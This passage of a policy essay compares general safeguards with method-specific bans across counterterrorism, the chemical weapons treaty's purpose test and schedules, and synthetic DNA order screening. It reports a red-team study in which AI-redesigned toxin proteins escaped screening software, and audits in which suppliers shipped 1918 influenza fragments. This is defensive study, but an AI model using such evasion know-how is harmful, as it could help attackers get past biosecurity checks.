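General laws did worse than either barrier. In 1984 Congress made taking American hostages punishable by up to life imprisonment, wherever it happened and whatever weapon was used, and authorised rewards for information about terrorists. Sandler reports that these laws had no statistically detectable effect on attacks against Americans. Most such attacks took place abroad, where the United States depended on other governments to hand over suspects, and few governments did so. United Nations conventions on hijacking and on crimes against diplomats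 also had no significant effect, because no central body could make signatories comply. The enforcement gap cancelled the advantage of having a rule that covers every method.

Using records of 1,101 attempted hijackings between 1931 and 2003, START's *Modeling Risk of Future Terrorist Attacks* reports that fewer people tried to divert airliners to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Cuba could enforce this law because hijackers who wanted to reach the country had to land there, so the authorities did not need to search for them or request their extradition. The same research, published as *Testing a rational choice model*, also found fewer attempts after airports installed metal detectors and put police at the checkpoints.

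Sandler recommends reducing terrorists' resources, since a poorer group can mount fewer attacks of any kind. This is the closest option to the general safeguard in the model. The reasoning is sound, but the evidence for it is thin. Raids on camps are one way to destroy resources, and their results were poor. After the American raid on Libya in 1986, terrorism rose at first and was back at its old level within months. After Israeli raids on Palestinian bases, it returned to its average within three quarters. Freezing terrorists' money might work better, but after a quick start in late 2001, governments had made little further progress by 2003. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) lists another option, making nonviolent action easier so that a group has more reason to choose it.

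### What the reviews found

The criminologists Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006) searched more than 20,000 publications on terrorism for evaluations of measures against it. Only seven met their standard of moderate rigour and fell within their field. *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, their review, supports Enders and Sandler on metal detectors. Its average estimate was 6.3 fewer hijackings per period, usually a quarter, and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds. The combined estimate was about one fewer attack, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.9 fewer to 1.0 more, so the change was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

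That is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of the five studies of metal detectors, and most of the five used the same database. Lum and colleagues warned that they were averaging over different periods and kinds of event, and that some of the results were not independent. They also found no reliable effect from protecting embassies and diplomats, but their average for those measures mixes barricades, assassinations, threats and hijackings, so a fall in one could hide a rise in another.

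Studies of ordinary crime, by contrast, have found limited substitution. In 2009 the criminologists Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means changing a place or product to make a crime harder to commit. They looked for displacement, the criminologists' term for substitution, which also covers moving to another place or time. It appeared in 26 per cent of 574 observations. In 27 per cent, crime also fell where the measure did not apply, a result called diffusion of benefits. When crime did move, less tended to move than was prevented, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, which publishes guides for police. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about police operations in small areas in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (2011), and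 judged diffusion more likely than displacement.

These reviews refute the claim that offenders blocked from one method always commit crimes another way or somewhere else. They probably miss some switching, because an evaluator who counts burglaries in the neighbouring streets won't notice a burglar who takes up card fraud. The 26 per cent is a share of observations, so it does not mean that a quarter of the prevented crimes happened elsewhere.

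Later work on terrorism mostly agrees with the crime studies. Hsu (2011), in *Unstoppable?*, used a newer database to test three security measures and found no displacement in most cases. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, examined attacks from 1994 to 2013. They found that after the September 2001 attacks, terrorism fell both inside the United States and against American targets abroad, although tighter security at home might have been expected to push attackers abroad.

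The attacks that remained were deadlier. In *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2020) report that 23 per cent of attacks on American targets abroad killed somebody before October 2001, and about 64 per cent did afterwards. Much of that rise came from Iraq and Afghanistan, where the United States was at war. Without those two countries, the share still rose by 18 percentage points, while it did not change significantly for other countries' targets. The researchers attribute the rise to American counterterrorism, but that included two invasions as well as locks and checkpoints, and their comparison can't separate the effects of the invasions from those of the security measures.

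### Who switches and who gives up

People who switch methods tend to have an aim they can achieve in several ways. A group that wants publicity or the release of prisoners can get it by seizing an aircraft, an embassy or a businessman. Someone who hijacks an airliner to get to Cuba has no use for a kidnapping, and a thief who wants one particular kind of car has little use for another. In the model, their next best method is worth almost nothing to them.

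Whether attackers switch methods also depends on skill and distance. In the University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism*, Enders describes terrorists as moving to "other similar types of attacks", which fits the shift from hijacking to other hostage-taking. Hsu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the absence of displacement after 2001. Most groups hostile to the United States were fighting local conflicts against local targets, and only a handful had ever managed an operation in another country. Most had never been able to attack the American targets that were closed off, so they carried on as before.

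A legislator's choice of safeguard therefore depends on who the attackers are. A well-funded organisation with a broad aim and many skills will probably find another method, so the case for a general safeguard is strong. Where most offenders are opportunists or know only one method, a ban or barrier against that method can prevent most of the harm, even if a few determined people get round it.

These findings are harder to apply to a new technology. The detector studies covered five years of attacks before the policy and many years after it, in categories that hardly changed. A legislator who must act on a new tool has little or no such record. Even for airports, the evidence is old. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's guide to what works in criminal justice, bases its rating of passenger screening on studies of measures from the early 1970s and includes no measures introduced since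 2001.

Newer security devices may not have the effect their buyers expect. In *Security Theatrics* (2025), researchers asked a national sample to imagine being attackers choosing between airport scenes. Dogs and most other visible security put them off, but biometric scanners made a target more attractive. The participants were ordinary people playing a part, so the result doesn't show what terrorists would do, but it is a reason to test such devices.

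New tools can also change the numbers in the model. A ban on hijacking is much better than the general safeguard when the alternative attack does 1 unit of damage. If cheap software or better explosives raise that damage to 8, the ban becomes worse than the general safeguard, even if it is enforced just as well. The ban can also become the better choice if defenders find a way to block the alternative. An estimate of switching made in the 1970s or 1980s reflects how good the substitutes were then, so a legislator who relies on it today has to check whether they have improved.

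## The ban on chemical weapons by purpose

A state can get around a ban on one poison gas by switching to another, and chemists can invent new ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which countries began signing in 1993 and which took effect in April 1997, deals with this by banning toxic chemicals according to their intended use. It also lists specific chemicals for inspectors to work from.

### Purpose, type and quantity

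Article II of the treaty, as published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, defines toxic chemicals broadly. A toxic chemical is any chemical that, by interfering with how the body works, can kill, temporarily disable or permanently injure people or animals, regardless of its origin or how it is made. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient used to make one, is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose.

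Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement. Armed forces may also use toxic substances for purposes that do not depend on their toxicity, such as fuelling some rockets. A water company can therefore keep tonnes of chlorine to disinfect its supply, but the same chlorine in a bomb is a chemical weapon. The quantity held must also fit the purpose, which helps because nobody can observe intent directly. A laboratory that tests gas masks needs very little nerve agent, so a government that holds tonnes of it cannot credibly claim it is for testing masks.

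Lawyers call this ban by purpose the general-purpose criterion. It covers agents that nobody has invented yet, because a new poison made as a weapon is illegal as soon as it is made, even if governments have not voted to ban it and do not know its formula.

### What the earlier treaties got wrong

In 1899 governments at a conference in The Hague promised not to use projectiles whose sole object was to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it, so they used no projectiles. The narrow wording was only part of the problem, because both sides went on to fire gas shells despite a broader 1907 rule against poisoned weapons.

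Diplomats tried again at a naval conference in Washington in 1922. According to The Trench's *Before the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, a subcommittee concluded that governments could not restrict the manufacture of particular gases, since several had growing peacetime uses, and that limits could not be based on "the kinds of gases". The subcommittee proposed only to protect cities and other large groups of non-combatants from gas. The American delegation persuaded the conference to condemn all use of gas in war, but the treaty never took effect because France, for unrelated reasons, did not ratify it.

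In 1925 an American senator, Theodore Burton, proposed banning exports of poison gas. According to Arms Control Law's *The Geneva Protocol at 90, Part 1* (2015), scientists told the delegates that industry used all the materials for chemical warfare every day. An export ban would also have left countries without a chemical industry vulnerable to those that had one. The delegates instead agreed on the Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. It did not ban making or storing them, it provided for no inspections, and several countries later broke it.

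League of Nations committees worked out the purpose test over the next few years, and it first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s. The test let a government ban chemical weapons without closing its dye works and fertiliser plants, which solved the problem that had caused earlier proposals to fail. The 1993 treaty kept the test and added inspections.

### Why inspectors have a list

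Inspectors can measure what is in a chemical plant's tanks but cannot see what the owner plans to do with it, and the OPCW cannot visit every factory that handles toxic chemicals. The treaty's annex therefore contains three lists, called schedules, which determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Article II's definition of a toxic chemical mentions the schedules only as a means of applying "verification measures", so a chemical left off them is still illegal as a weapon.

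Schedule 1 contains known warfare agents and their last-stage ingredients, for which industry has almost no use. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals with more commercial uses and have looser rules. Governments must declare each plant whose yearly tonnage exceeds a threshold set by the treaty. The negotiators also wanted some oversight of factories that make nothing on the lists. The chairman's paper, the Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note on the draft Chemical Weapons Convention* (June 1992), describes a compromise under which governments declare any site that makes more than 200 tonnes a year of unlisted organic chemicals. For compounds containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements common in chemical weapons, the threshold is 30 tonnes.

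Politics shaped the schedules as much as chemistry did. Some delegations wanted botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known, on Schedule 2, because the existing treaty on biological weapons had no inspections. Others objected, and the chairman left it out. Using it as a weapon remained illegal, but nobody had to declare it under the chemical weapons treaty.

A list also makes some breaches easier to prove. A government that makes a significant amount of a Schedule 1 agent at an undeclared site has broken a rule, whatever it says the agent was for.

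### Novichok in Salisbury

On 4 March 2018 somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. The Skripals survived, but in nearby Amesbury Dawn Sturgess handled the perfume bottle in which the attackers had carried the agent, and she died. An inquiry concluded in December 2025 that Russia was responsible, according to the British envoy Rampling's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

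The schedules had not changed since 1997 and did not mention Novichoks. Books and articles had discussed the agents for years, but the published formulas contradicted each other. Kelle (2022) explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* that the OPCW's scientific advisers looked into the agents in 2011 and found nothing they could verify.

Despite this gap, Britain told the OPCW's Executive Council within days that Russia was probably involved in the use of a chemical weapon and had failed for years to declare a programme dating from the 1970s. Britain did not have to show that the agent was on a list. It also asked the OPCW to send a team, which took its own samples. By 12 April several independent laboratories had confirmed the chemical's identity. In January 2019, with the agent still unlisted, the European Union imposed sanctions on four Russian military intelligence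 officials. Russia denied the accusations, and nobody could force it to hand over suspects or records.

Updating the schedules took much longer. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an amendment in October 2018, and Russia made a rival proposal the next month. The Executive Council backed the joint proposal and rejected Russia's. Russia objected to the first decision and Burundi to the second, so both proposals went to the annual conference of all member states. In November 2019 the conference adopted the joint proposal and a reduced version of the Russian one. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the attack.

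Part of the argument was about how wide a list entry should be. Molecules in the families covered by the joint proposal have four positions that can hold a carbon chain, and the proposal allowed up to ten carbon atoms in each. That limit allows 879 different chains. Two of the positions can also hold a hydrogen atom, which gives 880 options each. The other two are on the same nitrogen atom, so their order does not matter, and they give 879 × 880 ÷ 2 = 386,760 pairs. The proposal therefore covered 880 × 880 × 386,760, or about 300 billion, possible molecules, not counting those with ring-shaped chains. Russia's equivalent entries, which allowed only one or two carbon atoms, covered seven molecules.

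Russia complained, fairly, that the wide families probably included some molecules that were not very toxic, but narrow entries are easy to evade by adding a carbon atom. Wide entries cover more of what the purpose test covers but are less convenient to use. Kelle points out that a chemist can tell whether a molecule belongs to a family, but many of the officials who apply the rules are not chemists.

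### What had to wait for the amendment

Routine monitoring of the new Schedule 1 chemicals began only with the amendment. According to OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), governments had to report transfers of these chemicals between countries from 7 June 2020. Existing laboratories that meant to keep working with them in 2021 had to declare themselves by 2 October, and an initial inspection would follow. Governments' yearly reports did not have to cover anything done before 7 June. OPCW inspectors also needed reference data to recognise the chemicals, and the organisation's Executive Council approved entries for its database in March 2021 and March 2022.

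Countries then had to update their own regulations to match. Australia did so on 7 June 2020, after finding that nobody there was interested in making the chemicals, according to DFAT's *Amendment of the Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Regulations 1997*. The changes took effect for Canada only on 5 February 2021, according to the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).

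Listing the agent earlier would probably not have prevented the Salisbury attack. The schedules work mainly on governments and companies that declare what they have, and a state running a secret programme would not have declared the agent. Listing does help keep legitimate laboratories and traders from supplying someone by accident.

The new entries also soon proved incomplete. In August 2020, just over two months after the amendment took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned. The OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of two of the new entries but matched neither. The poisoning was still a use of a chemical weapon. Kelle concludes that no list will ever be complete. The same is true of the lists of dangerous organisms that companies use to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

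Some people who follow the treaty expect AI to add to the difficulty. Kelle cites a 2022 study that used machine learning to predict the toxicity of possible Novichoks, to prepare for agents that nobody has identified. In *NGO Statement*, Roul and Kiyaei told OPCW members that AI could improve verification but also brings new risks, and asked for early action. The OPCW's *Director-General* news page reports German and South Korean funding for a conference on using AI to carry out the treaty. Article II treats a molecule the same whether a person or a computer designed it. Faster design would mainly be a problem for the schedules, which took 27 months to catch up with an agent that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier.

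### Drugs that knock people out

Armies may not use riot control agents such as tear gas as a method of warfare, but police may use them. According to the chairman's 1992 paper, the ban in war exists because armies allowed to use disabling chemicals might develop a new generation of them, and nobody could then tell "real" chemical weapons from "non-lethal" ones.

The ban by purpose is easy to apply on a battlefield. *Statement of the European Union* (Attas, 2026) reports that by March 2026 Ukraine had recorded more than 12,500 cases of Russian forces using riot control agents against its soldiers, and that laboratories working for the OPCW had found the tear gas CS or its traces in the samples they tested. Dropping grenades into trenches is clearly not riot policing, but enforcement of the ban has not stopped the attacks.

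Drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as the anaesthetic fentanyl, are harder to classify. Police can use them to make hostage-takers unconscious, but the dose needed can be close to one that stops breathing. The treaty permits "law enforcement including domestic riot control purposes". Some governments and lawyers read "including" to mean that police may use chemicals other than riot control agents. Their opponents reply that the type and quantity of a chemical must still fit the purpose, and that nobody can control how much each person in a room breathes in.

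In October 2002 Chechen gunmen held about 800 people hostage in a Moscow theatre. Russian forces pumped in a gas based on fentanyl-type drugs and stormed the building. More than 120 hostages died, nearly all of them from the gas. Russia regarded the operation as lawful, and no OPCW body found a breach.

An editorial in the Harvard Sussex Program's *Chemical Weapons Convention Bulletin* (March 1994) had already discussed whether the separate ban on disabling chemicals in war might weaken the general one, and suggested that the separate ban could be read as only an extra protection. In *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents*, Chayes, Meselson and Smith thought the text was clear, because every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical and so must pass the purpose test. Their argument settles whether the test applies, but not which drugs police may use.

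In December 2021 the member states voted that spraying such drugs as an aerosol is inconsistent with law enforcement purposes. Russia and China were among those against. The vote came 19 years after the siege and did not change the treaty's wording. Listing the drugs in a schedule could have settled the matter, but hospitals need them, and a chemist could have altered a molecule to avoid the listing.

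### The biological treaty, which has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is equally general. It bans germs and toxins unless their types and quantities make sense for preventing disease, protection or some other peaceful purpose. It has no inspectors or schedules. A country that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations, which are voluntary, or complain to the United Nations Security Council.

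The Soviet Union, one of the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention, broke it on a very large scale. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than 60 people in the city of Sverdlovsk, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 the American biologist Matthew Meselson took a team there. They found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory, and that farm animals had died further away in the same direction. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed an institute in the Soviet biological weapons programme, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued in breach of the treaty.

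When the United States accused the Soviet Union in 1980 of violating the biological weapons treaty at Sverdlovsk, the treaty gave no country the right to inspect the site. The chemical weapons treaty does allow inspections, though they have not stopped Russia or Syria from using banned weapons. Inspectors supervised the destruction of every declared stockpile, some 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, by July 2023. No country could have confirmed anything similar under the biological treaty.

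A recent case falls under both treaties. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. The Government of Sweden's *Joint statement by The UK, Sweden, France, Germany, and The Netherlands* (2026) announced that the five countries' laboratories had found epibatidine in samples from his body. Epibatidine is a poison that occurs in South American frogs and that chemists can also synthesise, and it is not on any schedule. Russia denied the poisoning and argued that toxins fall only under the biological treaty, although the definition in Article II of the chemical treaty covers chemicals of any origin. Rampling thanked the OPCW's Director-General for confirming that the chemical treaty applies.

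The five governments said that Russia had broken both treaties but reported the case only to the OPCW. The Lieber Institute's *The Alleged Poisoning of Alexei Navalny* (2026) attributes the choice to the OPCW's powers to investigate. A complaint under the biological treaty would have gone to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

The OPCW route may not achieve much more. Members can demand an inspection at short notice, but none ever has, according to Meduza's *Europe says it has proof Russia fatally poisoned Alexey Navalny*. In Meduza's *Why did Russia kill Navalny with a lethal frog toxin?* (2026), Marc-Michael Blum, a former head of the OPCW's laboratory, estimates that such a killing takes about 10 milligrams of toxin. He thinks an ordinary laboratory probably made the toxin and could have cleaned up before inspectors arrived. Rampling said in March 2026 that Russia still had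 to answer formal questions about the death. Members of the biological weapons treaty are discussing verification measures for a review conference in 2027.

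## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Biologists who need a particular gene usually send its sequence, a string of the letters A, C, G and T, to a company that makes the DNA and ships it to them. From the order, the company learns what DNA the customer wants and who the customer is. For that reason, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, argues in *How to secure the DNA supply chain* that synthetic DNA is currently the most promising place to prevent the misuse of biology.

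Someone who wants to build a dangerous virus from its published sequence needs the physical DNA, whether they learned the method from a textbook, a colleague or an AI model. A company that refuses the order stops them without knowing where they learned it. Screening is therefore specific to one technology, DNA synthesis, but it works the same way whether the buyer's knowledge came from AI or elsewhere.

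Screening has no effect on attacks that don't involve ordering DNA. A thief could take a culture from a laboratory freezer, and a government with its own laboratories can make its own DNA, as a successor to the Soviet biological programme presumably would.

### What a supplier checks

In 2002 researchers made poliovirus chemically. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey trace what followed in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (2026). Private developers wrote screening software in the mid-2000s for companies that chose to use it. The US government issued guidance in 2010 as a voluntary "best practice", and the industry turned the guidance into its own standards.

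Screening software compares each order with databases of known pathogens, toxins and regulated organisms, and flags close matches. It compares both the DNA and the protein it encodes, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*. Staff then check whether the customer and institution behind a flagged order are genuine and whether the stated research makes sense. A flagged order may still be filled, since a laboratory developing a vaccine may have a good reason to want part of a virus.

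The database works like the chemical weapons treaty's schedules, and the questions about the customer work like its purpose test. A flawed database therefore matters less where staff also check customers well, but staff usually look closely at a customer only after the software flags an order.

The software works well on ordinary sequences. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sent developers a test set without telling them which sequences were dangerous. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* reports that every tool flagged more than 95 per cent of the dangerous sequences and had an overall accuracy above 97 per cent. Many of the remaining disagreements were about what should count as dangerous.

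### Proteins redesigned by AI

A database search can only find sequences that resemble those in the database. Some AI tools redesign proteins in ways that change the sequence a great deal but may preserve the shape, and perhaps the function. In October 2023, Microsoft researchers Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann began investigating whether such tools could defeat screening software.

The researchers first tested ricin, a plant poison. Up to 100 per cent of the altered versions escaped detection, according to Ticong's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* (2025). The team treated the result as a zero-day, the computer security term for a flaw that defenders have not yet had a chance to fix, and brought in screening companies and DNA manufacturers.

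The full study, part of the team's *Paraphrase Project*, appeared in *Science* in October 2025. The researchers took 72 proteins of concern, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and used open-source design software to generate about 76,000 altered versions. The four screening tools they tested caught nearly all the original proteins. Schneier's *The AI-Designed Bioweapon Arms Race* reports that two of the tools did well on the altered versions, one had mixed results and one missed most of them. One tool flagged only about 23 per cent of the altered versions.

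Most of the developers then updated their software. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report in *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* that average detection rose to 72 per cent of all the altered versions, and to 97 per cent of those that computer predictions rated likelier to work like the original. The second figure is more relevant because a toxin that has lost its function is harmless, but its reliability depends on how accurate the predictions are.

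The researchers made none of the proteins, so nobody knows how many of the altered versions would have been toxic, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The study tested software but not the staff who question customers, and it could not show how often real buyers try to order DNA for such proteins. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA manufacturer, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. That is reassuring, but it means the evidence on screening comes from tests rather than from real attackers it stopped.

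In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (2026), much the same team tested the updated software harder. The researchers concluded that it holds up against the design tools now in wide use, based partly on a separate laboratory study of harmless proteins in which design tools seemed unable to make proteins that both kept working and differed enough to escape detection. The team expects the protection to weaken as design tools improve, and it would fail against working proteins with little resemblance to anything in nature. Screening sequences by their predicted function instead of their appearance could help, but no software for this is ready for use.

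Schneier, who co-wrote *How AI Could Write Our Laws*, is not optimistic about who will win this race. The episode still supports part of his earlier argument. The developers repaired a general safeguard without any rule about AI, and the same update should also catch a protein that a human expert redesigned. But the repair depended on specialists who knew what AI design tools could do and went looking for the flaw. If nobody had paid for that work, relying on existing institutions would have left the flaw in place.

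### Novices in a laboratory

Screening matters more if AI models let many more people use the DNA they buy. The best public test of this is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them access to a lab in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025.

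The tasks modelled the steps of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, using a virus suited to ordinary laboratory work. Nobody taught the participants how to do them. A control group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

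Four of the 77 participants with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). This difference could easily be due to chance, but with only nine successes, the trial could also easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they estimated a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

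Other results suggest a modest benefit. In growing human cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded against 55 per cent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. It also got further into most of the procedures. A statistical model fitted afterwards to all the tasks estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range includes no benefit, but even its upper end is evidence against the idea that these models turned novices into competent virologists.

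The same models did well on written tests, but the effect was small because they often recommended the wrong materials and novices could not easily tell. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video shows what a healthy dish of cells looks like.

Participants in the trial by Hong and colleagues chose materials from a stocked inventory instead of buying them, which is the trial's most important limit for DNA screening. It measured whether AI helps with laboratory work, but did not test whether a model could help somebody get past a supplier's screening.

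The models in the trial are more than a year old, and developers have since become more worried in their assessments. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers known kinds of weapon. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing that month in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened. Nobody has publicly repeated the laboratory trial at that scale with 2026 models, so the newer judgements rest on weaker evidence about what novices can do.

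### Suppliers that do not check

Screening can stop only buyers who order from companies that screen. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group with a common screening protocol, have about 80 per cent of the world market, so at worst about one order in five goes to a company that checks nothing. Coverage looks much worse when counted by company. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide have screening that an outsider can identify. Some of the others may screen without announcing it, and many are in countries whose governments have not considered screening.

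The market share overstates the protection against a determined attacker, because a customer who knows which companies do not screen can place every order with them. This is substitution again, from one supplier to another, and 80 per cent coverage may only inconvenience a group that can plan and make enquiries.

Audits have also found weaknesses. Rey Edison and Shay Toner, who worked under the biologist Kevin Esvelt at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ordered pieces of the 1918 influenza virus to see whether anyone would stop them. Several commercial suppliers sent the pieces. The consortium's members screen orders, so the test suggests that adopting a protocol does not guarantee that staff apply it well, particularly when checking who the customer is.

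In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, explains why good intentions aren't enough to ensure that companies screen orders. Screening costs money, delays orders and occasionally forces a company to turn a customer away. A competitor that skips screening can win that customer. Gammack calls the present arrangement "largely an honor system" and asks Congress for enforceable rules.

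In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, along with Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in a safeguard that other companies would operate. The manufacturers' support is better evidence that the rules are workable, because they would have to pay for the checks.

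### The law at the end of 2026

The United States first tied screening to federal funding through a 2024 framework, which required laboratories with federal life sciences grants to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened orders. The framework's first stage was due to begin on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, and the replacement arrived 15 months late.

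On 5 November 2026 the White House issued NSTM-6, a memorandum on screening orders for synthetic DNA, which comes fully into force in October 2027. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two staff of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit group, describes its main requirements. Anyone with federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must use screening software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will also test suppliers by acting as an attacker, whereas earlier policy largely relied on suppliers' own assurances.

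The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, which let laboratories make DNA themselves instead of ordering it from a company. These machines may run only jobs that verified software has authorised, except during limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. In effect, this technology-specific rule moves the check from the company into the machine, so the general safeguard still works when laboratories no longer need to order DNA.

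The penalties give laboratories a strong reason to comply. A recipient who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, the American law against defrauding the government.

Because the policy depends on federal grants, it does not cover private companies and individuals who take no federal money. *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs* estimates that about 25 per cent of American research on human pathogens has no federal funding, and somebody planning an attack is unlikely to apply for a grant. Certified suppliers may well screen all their customers, because running two systems would be awkward, but they are not obliged to. A supplier that sells only to private customers gains little by joining.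 NIST's duties depend on its budget, and a later president could withdraw the policy.

Two bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would extend screening beyond federal grantees. Neither had become law by early December. The Senate bill, sponsored by Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, would cover every supplier selling to American customers and provide for audits and adversarial testing, according to AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Both bills will lapse if they have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the new Congress to merge them early in its term and give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules.

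The United Kingdom relies on non-binding screening guidance that the government published in October 2024. The Biological Weapons Act 1974 makes it a crime to develop or possess a biological weapon, however the person obtained the materials, but it does not require suppliers to screen orders. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to check risky products and the people buying them. The proposal creates no duties until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text and it takes effect.

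American rules could affect suppliers abroad before European rules do. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, note that foreign suppliers who want access to the American market may have to screen, and that a company with a system for American orders may use it for others. This is plausible for large exporters, but it would not reach a small supplier that sells only in its own country.

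None of these governments requires every supplier to screen its orders. This legal gap would exist even without AI, since a company that doesn't screen would miss the original ricin gene as easily as a version redesigned by AI.

### Should the models be limited as well?

Some writers doubt that screening would be enough even if every supplier did it. A contagious engineered virus copies itself, and a government can't recall it or compensate for the deaths. Officials improve most safeguards after seeing how they failed, but a pandemic may kill too many people for that approach to be acceptable. These writers argue that if one failure could be that bad, it is worth blocking the attack at an earlier step too, by limiting what AI models will do or who can use them.

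Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reply in a further essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by extending their argument about controls on dangerous materials to the screening of orders. They add that limits on models also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Their reply is a good reason to adopt screening first, but the history of voluntary screening suggests that governments can agree on a downstream check for years without requiring it.

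A rough calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose N people attempt an attack, a share *a* of them could not carry it out without an AI model, and limits on models stop a share *m* of those. Screening then stops a share *s* of the rest. The number who get through is N × (1 − *a* × *m*) × (1 − *s*).

If four of ten attempted attacks depend on AI, limits on AI models that stop half of those four would leave eight attempts. If screening catches 80 per cent of attempts, two get through without the limits and 1.6 with them. If screening catches only 20 per cent, because attackers can find a careless supplier, the figures are 8 and 6.4. Without the limits, improving screening from 20 to 80 per cent reduces the number that get through by six, while adding the limits reduces it by at most 1.6.

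On these invented figures, mandatory screening is the first priority, and limits on models are more valuable when screening is weak. The answer depends mainly on *a*. The Hong trial suggests that *a* was small in mid-2025. If it has risen since, as the newer assessments imply, limits are worth more. AI could also lower *s* for attackers who use it to design sequences that the software misses, and a single figure for *s* doesn't reflect that difference between attackers.

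An attempt that gets through matters more when its harm can't be undone. Reducing the number that get through from 2 to 1.6 might not justify restricting a useful technology if the harm were a stolen payment, but it could if the harm were a pandemic. Restrictions could also do irreversible harm. Researchers use these models to develop vaccines and to improve the screening software itself, so broad limits that slowed this work could lead to deaths.

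Several organisations want both general resilience and restrictions on specific capabilities. In *Converging Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists recommends delaying and restricting access to capabilities that favour attackers, and adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". IFP would delay bad actors' access to the most dangerous capabilities to give defences time to improve. It also counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, so even screening, which almost everybody supports, has very few staff.

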